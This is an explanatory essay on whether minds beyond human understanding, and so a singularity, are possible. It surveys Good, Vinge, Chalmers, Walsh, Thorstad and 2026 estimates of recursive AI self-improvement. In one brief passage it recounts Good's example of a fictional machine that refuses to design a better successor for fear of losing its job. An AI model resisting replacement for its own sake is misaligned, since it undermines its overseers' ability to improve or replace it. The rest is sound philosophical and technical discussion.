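# Is the singularity impossible? Human understanding and the possibility of minds beyond it

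## The singularity and minds beyond human understanding

The singularity is a hypothetical point in history when minds far more capable than human ones come into existence and people can no longer understand or foresee events. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Since the 1950s, writers on technology have used the word for several different ideas. Most of these writers expect the new minds to be machines. Some people reject the idea of a singularity because they believe no mind could be beyond human understanding.

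### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. That is one sentence in some fifty pages, and since it is Ulam's paraphrase, it does not settle which of the two men picked the word. Nothing in it concerns superhuman minds. (In complex analysis an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes on very nearly every possible value, however close in one looks. Both men knew the technical meaning, but Ulam does not mention whether they had it in mind.)

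According to the obituary, von Neumann also regretted late in life that no one person could any longer have more than a passing acquaintance with more than a third of pure mathematics. Human beings had produced all of it, but there was too much for one person to learn.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) supplied machines that design machines as the mechanism missing from Ulam's sentence. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument is only a few lines long. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows.

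1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That successor is a better designer than its own designer was, so it too can design a machine better than itself, and so on down the line.

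Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The reasoning in steps 4 and 5 comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), he also adds a condition that Good left out, that each machine must do what it is capable of doing. The argument also assumes that every gain in intelligence produces another gain of useful size, which critics such as Thorstad dispute.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by reproduction. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. In the other objection, from a science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. Good thought the machine could still improve itself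 gradually by acquiring new equipment.

He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guesses about its construction were much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a strong command of language, which would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. He said little about what would follow, except that machines would design all the later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

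The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge began with that ignorance. He had introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, according to Chalmers, and ten years later he wrote the essay that spread it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated the superhuman mind as the essence of the event. Without it, he thought, faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. With it, the world would reach a point where "our models must be discarded". He named four routes by which such a mind might come about:

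- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single intelligent entity;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Of the four routes, Vinge tied all but the biological one to progress in computer hardware. Judging mainly by that progress, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also suspected that networks and interfaces would produce it more easily than artificial intelligence would, because anyone who builds on a human mind starts with the hardest problems already solved.

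Vinge then distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equivalent to a human one but running faster. At a million times the speed of its keepers, it would get through about 2,700 years of thought in one of their days. "Strong superhumanity" is more than speed, and Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely, so he offered a comparison. If a dog's mind ran very fast through the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, it seems unlikely that it would reach any human insight. The outcome might be different if somebody rewired the dog's mind first. People who deny that any mind could be beyond human understanding are denying strong superhumanity. They can accept the weak kind, since a sped-up human thought is still a human thought.

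Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never come. He mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines. He also mentioned a conjecture that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. These doubts all concern machines, so even if every one of them were correct, a biologically altered brain could still exceed ours.

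### Three senses of the word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were combining separate theses about the singularity into one. He sorted them into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and what he called the event horizon. Their core claims support one another, but each can be true without the others.

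*Accelerating change* is the thesis that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Computer chips improved in this way, doubling in power roughly every two years for decades, but people still designed each generation and others could explain how the chips worked.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's process, and Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for it. He separates it from a speed explosion, which needs only faster machines. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

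2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

An endless series of doublings fits into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which exceeds any finite level before the four years end. Nearly all of this growth comes at the very end. After ten generations, with about a day and a half left, the machines are only about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers points out that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

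An intelligence explosion could happen without speeding up technology elsewhere or producing a mind that people cannot understand. A laboratory's machines might design better successors for ten rounds, each quicker than the last, and then hit a physical limit. If the machines left full design notes, the staff might understand them after a few years of study. If the owners also let nothing out of the building, technology elsewhere would move no faster than before.

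In Vinge's sense, the singularity is an *event horizon*, a point past which humans cannot understand or predict events because minds greater than theirs are at work. This could happen without accelerating technology or an intelligence explosion. Suppose a rare change to one person's brain gives her thoughts that nobody else can follow, however long she explains them. She governs a country in a century of stagnant technology and never tries to make another mind like her own. Her subjects would live among events they cannot understand.

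The core claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky noted that their strongest versions contradict each other. Extending today's curves of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what such machines will do. It also contradicts a full-blown intelligence explosion, in which progress would be faster than those curves predict.

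From here on, "singularity" with no further label means the event horizon. Even this sense combines two ideas, that we can't predict superior minds and that we can't understand them. Yudkowsky illustrated its strong version with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, arguing that to know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. His example concerns prediction, but something can be unpredictable without having a superior mind, as the roll of a fair die is. The impossibility claim depends on whether understanding fails.

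### The impossibility claim

The objection to the singularity is short enough to write out in full.

1. The singularity requires a mind beyond human understanding.
2. No mind beyond human understanding is possible.
3. So there can be no singularity.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is true by definition when "singularity" means the event horizon, but false when it means accelerating change or an intelligence explosion, as the chip industry and the imaginary laboratory show. The argument can therefore rule out a singularity only in the event-horizon sense. Someone could accept it and still expect machines to overtake human scientists within a decade, as long as people could later understand what the machines had found.

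The rest of the argument depends on premise 2. This premise covers machines, altered human beings and anything else that might think, so the doubts Vinge listed about machines cannot establish it. Its best-developed defence, associated with the physicist David Deutsch and the novelist Greg Egan, is that human minds are already universal, in a sense drawn from the theory of computing.

### Computations and universal machines

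A computation is a process that turns some symbols into others by following fixed rules, each so simple that applying it takes no judgement. Take the job of deciding whether a row of strokes contains an odd or an even number of them. A machine starts at the left end of the row in a condition labelled "even", looks at one square at a time and obeys four rules:

| Condition | Symbol in the square | What the machine does |
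|---|---|---|
| even | stroke | changes to "odd", moves one square right |
| odd | stroke | changes to "even", moves one square right |
| even | blank | writes E and stops |
| odd | blank | writes O and stops |

When the machine is given five strokes, its condition changes to odd, even, odd, even, odd. Then it reaches the blank square, writes O and stops. It gets the right answer without needing any concept of an odd number.

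This machine can do only this one task. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all such machines, including ones for multiplication or chess, if their rules are given to it as symbols. We can write the four rules in a code and put them on the same strip as the strokes. A second machine then follows one fixed routine: it finds the rule that matches the current condition and symbol, does what the rule prescribes, and repeats. With the four rules and five strokes on its strip, the second machine also writes O. With the rules for multiplication on its strip, it multiplies without any change to its own workings.

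That second device is a universal machine, a computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Apart from their limited memory, an ordinary laptop and a properly designed machine of brass cogs are both universal.

The proviso about time and memory matters a great deal. A laptop can run a trillion steps in minutes, while the brass machine, at one step a second, would need almost 32,000 years. Universality also does not supply the rules a machine follows. A universal machine can run the best chess program ever written, but only after someone or something has written it. Turing proved in the same paper that there are well-defined questions that no machine of this kind can answer in every case, however long it runs.

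### AI at the end of 2026

Vinge's window closes in 2030, and AI has advanced a long way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days of November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, and that an OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their set of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. Their test covers chip design, biology and law, among other fields, and has a separate category for recursive self-improvement, the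 loop Good described. In September, OpenAI had announced that its GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do the whole range of human intellectual work, and the announcement is a company's description of its own product. None of these reports describes a result that people could not follow; for example, a programmer can understand and repair a browser flaw once a model has found it.

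## What a claim of impossibility has to prove

The claim that the singularity is impossible depends on the premise that no mind beyond human understanding is possible. People call things impossible for several reasons, some much weaker than others, and the best-known academic criticisms of the singularity give only the weaker ones.

### Impossible, impractical and unlikely

Something is logically impossible if assuming it leads to a contradiction, and no discovery in physics could make it possible. For example, there cannot be a largest prime number. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime would leave a remainder of 1, so it would have no prime divisor. This contradicts the fact that every whole number above 1 has one.

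Other things involve no contradiction but would break a law of nature. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Hossenfelder (2010) gives the example of a particle with mass that travels faster than light. She separates such cases from things that the laws allow but nobody could ever do, such as detecting a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity if gravity comes in quanta. According to calculations she cites, a detector the size of Jupiter would not pick up a single graviton in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement to the detector would make it collapse into a black hole.

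Finally, some things are possible but unlikely or slow. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if machine intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. A proof that it will grow at that rate would show that we won't live to see a thousandfold increase, but not that such an increase is impossible.

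Hossenfelder warns that proofs of impossibility in physics are only as good as their assumptions. The Coleman–Mandula theorem seemed to rule out a way of combining different symmetries of nature, but physicists found a loophole, which led to the theory of supersymmetry. She concludes that nobody can ever be certain that nature forbids something. Certainty is too strict a standard here, since it would keep us from ruling out even perpetual motion machines. A defender of the impossibility claim needs a case about as strong as the one against faster-than-light travel.

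### The burden on each side

"No mind beyond human understanding can exist" is a universal negative about every possible mind, in any material and on any planet. A single counterexample would refute it, and that mind would only have to be possible. Similarly, "There can be no black swans" is false if one could hatch, even if none ever has.

So nobody can establish the claim of impossibility by going through cases. Even if a critic shows that no present language model will ever outthink a physicist, and that no known drug will make a physicist much cleverer, another design or drug might succeed. The critic needs a general principle that also covers designs nobody has thought of.

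Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, observes that statements of the form "no machine will ever do X" have a poor record. Prominent computer scientists once said that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go, and machines went on to do both. Fox thinks only two such claims are safe: that no machine will transcend the laws of physics, and that no machine will compute a function that Turing machines cannot compute. These are the right kind of principle because they apply to every machine, whatever its design. But brains are physical objects too, so on Fox's reasoning both limits also apply to people, and neither shows that machines must stop at the human level.

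People who think such a mind is possible also need an argument. Describing one doesn't show that it could exist, since inventors have drawn detailed plans for perpetual motion machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised this objection to the singularity, comparing it with the domed cities and jet-pack commuting he read about as a child. A failed proof of impossibility doesn't show that such a mind is possible either. If neither side has a good argument, the reasonable answer is that we don't know.

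Predicting a singularity requires still more proof. The forecaster has to show that such a mind is possible, that there is a way to produce it, and that somebody will. Thorstad thinks a forecast of sustained and very fast growth in intelligence starts out implausible and therefore needs unusually strong evidence. He also says his reasons for doubt do not make such growth physically impossible. A person can consistently reject both the forecast and the impossibility claim.

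### Four grounds for impossibility

Four things, if true, could establish that there will never be a mind beyond human understanding.

| Ground | What its defender has to show | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on intelligence near the human level | No arrangement of matter can think much better than people do, and the limit lies roughly where we are | Every superhuman mind |
| A threshold past which all minds can understand the same things | The threshold exists, humans have passed it, and no difference among minds above it puts anything out of human reach | Every mind beyond human understanding, but not faster minds or ones that know more |
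| A barrier that keeps machines from having minds | A mind needs something that no machine can have, and a machine without it could not go beyond our understanding | Machine minds only |
| No path from here to there | Every route is closed, including routes nobody has tried | The arrival of such minds, but not their possibility |

Only the ceiling and the threshold would support the premise as it stands. A barrier for machines would not apply to an altered human brain. The lack of a path would support the conclusion that there will be no singularity, but by a different argument, since a certain arrangement of atoms might be a superhuman mind even if nothing anyone does will ever produce it.

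The threshold is the basis of Deutsch's and Egan's argument that human minds are universal. The ceiling has fewer defenders, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts the singularity, comes closest to being one. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) notes that physical law limits any thinking machine and that complex systems often have limits of their own. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on primate brain size, that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are near it, though he adds, fairly, that there is also little reason to suppose it must be far above us.

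Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if the limit of possible intelligence were near the human level. Human intelligence evolved recently, so evolution would have had to reach that limit just as we appeared. This makes a limit at our level unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers set out the fullest philosophical case that a path exists. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the same condition to each of them, that no "defeater" gets in the way:

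1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a general loss of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. So a lack of ability does not count as a defeater. If people are not clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves, premise 2 is false.

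One of his two arguments for premise 1 is about simulating a brain. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since, in Chalmers's example, better sex does not lead to cleverer babies. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a person is only more like that person. Programming and machine learning are more likely to be extendible, because programmers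 nearly always find ways to improve a program, and someone who has trained one system can usually improve the training and run it for longer. Chalmers thinks AI will either come from an extendible method or soon help people find one.

Premise 3 is Good's reasoning written as a proof by induction, in which every machine improves on its designer by at least as much as the first one did. With a 10 per cent gain each time, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The proof depends on the gain not shrinking. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*, which says that a more intelligent system is always better at designing intelligent systems, and by a matching proportion. He allows that it may fail at some point, but he needs it to hold only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

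Some critics say that intelligence is not a single thing measurable on one scale. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't depend on such a scale. It requires one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which improves when the first improves enough. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether the two improve together in machines.

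Even if every premise is true, the argument establishes only that a machine would be very intelligent, not whether people could understand it. The comparison with the mouse suggests that they could not, but someone who believes humans have crossed a threshold that mice have not will reject the comparison.

### Doubts about the growth

Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is no evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries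 may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

A lot of evidence suggests that research gets harder as a field matures. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Artificial researchers would face the same growing difficulty.

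If gains shrink quickly enough, endless improvement leads almost nowhere. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain followed by gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which would stop about 21 per cent above the starting point. Walsh imagines a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The system improves forever and never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, answers with another series:

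1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

Here the gains also shrink, but their total grows without limit. The reply correctly shows that diminishing returns do not by themselves create a ceiling. But it is a very weak defence of an explosion, because a system that improved in this way would need more than 12,000 improvements to become ten times as intelligent, and more than 10⁴³ to become a hundred times as intelligent.

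Bottlenecks are another problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps, such as mining materials and building factories, to be hard to speed up. He also mentions physical constraints. Transistors, for example, are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fast growth can therefore end much sooner than people expect. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

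His last doubt is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. But this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Walsh and Chalmers both note that the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another, and no one has found a scale for intelligence that everybody accepts.

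Walsh also argues that speed alone is not intelligence, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that still won't play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy thinks it might, given thousands of years of training, though he admits that nobody has run the experiment. He points out that an old processor too slow for live speech recognition can manage it when sped up. But that processor needs a speech-recognition program, and he and Walsh disagree about whether a dog's brain could ever acquire the equivalent for chess.

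Walsh also asks why growth should take off at human-level intelligence, which is only one point on a range that runs up from the cockroach. This is a reasonable question for Good and Chalmers, though Chalmers allows that the process might start below our level. It is a harder question for anyone who believes the impossibility claim, because if the human level isn't special, it is an odd place for a ceiling as well as for a threshold.

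Walsh takes most seriously the objection that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. People can learn to do particular things well but find it very hard to become more intelligent. In 2016 he added that machine learning had become much better at recognising speech, but human researchers had to improve its learning algorithms. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent machine would by definition surpass people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it assumes that such a machine already exists. Yampolskiy concedes that Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of the six.

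Walsh's final point is that some problems have no general solution, and others are so hard that even exponentially improving computers could not keep up. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would not have to solve those, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. (He also suggests that some undiscovered kind of computing might get round the limits. If Fox is right about physics, nothing can get round the limit on what is computable.)

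Thorstad and Walsh make a good case that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, or at least that nobody should count on one. Neither tries to show that a superhuman mind is impossible. Walsh says he is not predicting that machines will fall short of superhuman intelligence, and in 2016 he expected them to surpass humans in 30 or 40 years. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. We can't work out from his growth rates how large a jump would go beyond human understanding.

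### The feedback loop in 2026

When Walsh and Thorstad wrote, AI did little to improve AI. There is now something to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop would be strong enough to speed itself up. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and more capable models help researchers find more efficient algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

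return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficient algorithms on capability

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless somebody keeps adding them. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, even fully automated research might not cause one, because its returns could be too low.

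Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Acceleration without added resources requires the product of the three numbers to be at least 1, so the third must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the increase has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low.

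This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and its weakest part is the 9 per cent. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. In the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain. These are people's impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial. They find good evidence that the figure is rising, so the loop could still become strong enough in the near future. But the bar may also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that work already makes up much of the cost of research, resources are growing faster than the calculation assumes, so the return to research is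 lower and the bar is higher.

Crossing the bar might not lead to much. AI agents now outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the agents still fail most complex debugging tasks. If AI speeds up only one part of the research, progress will be fast at first and then limited by the slower part, as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would suggest. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Machines could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving at anything else, in which case Chalmers's second ability would not follow from the first.

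Heavy use of AI in a laboratory also does not show that the loop is working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each round of improvement has to add to the capacity for the next one. An assistant that writes most of a laboratory's code might save everyone time without adding to that capacity.

Even if recursive improvement proved weak, AI could still have other ways to surpass us. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level AI to a system more capable than large organisations of people: recursive improvement, building present systems on a larger scale, finding a new approach to AI, and joining very many AI agents into a collective. The report estimates that each year chips have improved by about 1.5 times, spending on them has grown 2.5 times, and algorithms have become three times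 as efficient. Together, these gains have increased effective computing power roughly tenfold every year, over a decade in which people did nearly all the research. Genewein and colleagues think that growth of this kind usually flattens out, but they don't claim to know where. To prove that superintelligence is impossible, a critic would have to show that progress flattens out too early on all four routes, and on the biological ones as well.

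## What "beyond human understanding" can mean

A machine more capable than any person brings about a singularity in the event-horizon sense only if people cannot understand it. Whether a machine meets this condition depends on what understanding is and how much of the machine people must fail to understand.

### What it is to understand something

Most people know that eclipses happen, but fewer understand why. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses a view, going back to Aristotle, that understanding an eclipse means knowing its cause. Other philosophers think understanding takes more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she would still have questions, and she might expect one high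 tide a day, on the side of the Earth facing the moon, when most coasts have two.

Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt therefore connect understanding with an ability to do things. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can tell what will happen if she changes a part. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who understands gases can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes testing people's understanding of technology in a similar way, by asking what would happen if something were different.

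The feeling of understanding something is a poor guide to whether a person understands it. De Regt argues that people can have either the feeling or the understanding without the other. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, or how a helicopter gets off the ground, but are badly wrong.

Three reasonable signs that a person understands something are that she can say why it is so, put it in her own words, and use it on a new case. Putting it in her own words is the least certain sign, because Grimm thinks people can understand some things without being able to articulate them. Understanding also comes in degrees, and a person can show some of these signs without the others.

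Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. I can tell you when a train leaves, but a teacher who explains diabetes has no guarantee that her students will understand it as she does. Grimm replies that understanding is sometimes just as easy to pass on. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once. But you already have the idea of traffic. Whether we understood the truths a superior mind told us would likewise depend on which ideas we had or could acquire.

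### Five senses

A mind could be beyond human understanding in at least five senses. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Sense | What people cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Say what the mind will do next | A chess champion, to a weaker player |
| Opaque | Follow the process inside it | A trained neural network, or a human brain |
| Unsurveyable | Take in its result as a whole, though they can check it | The computer proof of the four-colour theorem |
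| Practical gap | Grasp what it grasps within a lifetime, with the aids humans have | A truth whose shortest explanation runs to a trillion lines |
| Gap in principle | Grasp what it grasps with any amount of time, notes and teaching | No agreed example for humans; a dog and the idea of a prime number |

Whatever humans cannot understand in principle is also beyond them in practice. Otherwise, something can be beyond human understanding in one sense but not in another. For example, a result can be much too long to take in even though the researchers who obtained it know exactly how the program that produced it works.

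### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue was that nobody can foresee the moves of a much stronger player. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he adds that the outcome can still be predictable. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport may not know which way he will turn at the next junction, but she can be sure they will get there if she knows that he knows the roads and wants to take her there.

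Someone can be unable to predict any single step and still be confident of the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website LessWrong, explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with exactly those probabilities. You therefore give each move the same probability for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought was bad, you have probably missed a reason it is good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can expect different results from the same move probabilities because you cannot work out where every sequence of moves would lead.

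This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the other mind wants. If we didn't know its goal, we could predict much less, though the article suggests that we might still be able to tell from an alien machine's pipes and superconducting cables that it was well designed. We can also understand a move that we failed to predict. A commentator who did not see Kasparov's sacrifice coming can often explain afterwards why it worked, and recommend the same idea in another game.

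### Opaque minds, including our own

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that the way engineers train a neural network isn't mysterious. Students on a first course often write the training program themselves. But people generally can't look at the millions of numbers in the finished network and say what rule it follows.

Human brains are opaque too. People recognise faces easily but can't explain how they do it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also cites experiments in which patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres made up reasons for what they had done. If opacity were enough to put a mind beyond human understanding, other people's minds would already be beyond it.

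A theorem in Charlesworth (2019), *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, suggests that some of this opacity is permanent. It concerns whether human cognition could ever fully understand its own input and output, meaning which answers people give to which questions. Charlesworth uses a strict test of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, under which a person does not really understand something until she has taught it to a computer. Kurt Gödel argued for a limit of this kind in 1951, but his argument assumes that people reason infallibly, whereas Charlesworth's theorem allows them to make mistakes.

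According to the theorem, for any person, say Ann, either no computer program can exactly reproduce her answers, or there is a particular question about a program that she cannot answer correctly, or both. The argument comes from Turing's work on what machines cannot decide. Suppose a program reproduces all of Ann's answers. We can use it to build another program, Contrary, which works out how Ann would answer "Will Contrary ever stop?" and then does the opposite. If she would say yes, it runs forever, and if she would say no, it stops, so either answer is wrong.

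By Knuth's test, Ann cannot fully comprehend herself in either case. Nor can any finite group of people without outside help fully comprehend itself, even all of humanity working together. Charlesworth's result concerns a system that only matches the group. He remarks that it might not be surprising if a group could not understand an AI system superior to itself.

Still, this is a small blind spot. Only Ann's first answer counts, so she can say no, watch Contrary stop, and learn that she was wrong. Her neighbour may well get the question right. Ann could also understand very well how the program works and still get this one question wrong. Since the theorem applies to every reasoner, a superintelligence would have a blind spot of its own. The theorem gives us no reason to think that one mind could understand things another could not.

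### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring regions must have different colours. Two mathematicians published proofs in 1879 and 1880, and according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) each proof stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof in 1976. In outline, it goes like this:

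1. Suppose some maps need more than four colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. Appel and Haken have a list of arrangements of regions, and this map must contain at least one of them.
3. Every arrangement on the list is "reducible". If a map contains it, we can make a smaller map, and any way of colouring the smaller map with four colours gives us a way of colouring the original with four.
4. So we can shrink our map. The result needs only four colours, because it is smaller than the smallest exception. But then the original needs only four as well, which contradicts step 1.

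The outline is easy enough to follow, but the list is usually said to contain 1,834 arrangements. Aberdein, in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, gives 1,482. A computer took more than a month to check them, and no one could feasibly do it by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had turned mathematics into an experimental science. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they believed that carefully written programs are reliable, and pure reason cannot establish that. Tyler Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey agree with him. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing her memory, and nobody calls her result experimental. Appel and Haken's computer did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they knew what it was doing at every stage. Burge contrasts this with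 a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. We might trust him because of his record, but we would not have the same kind of grounds for believing his theorems.

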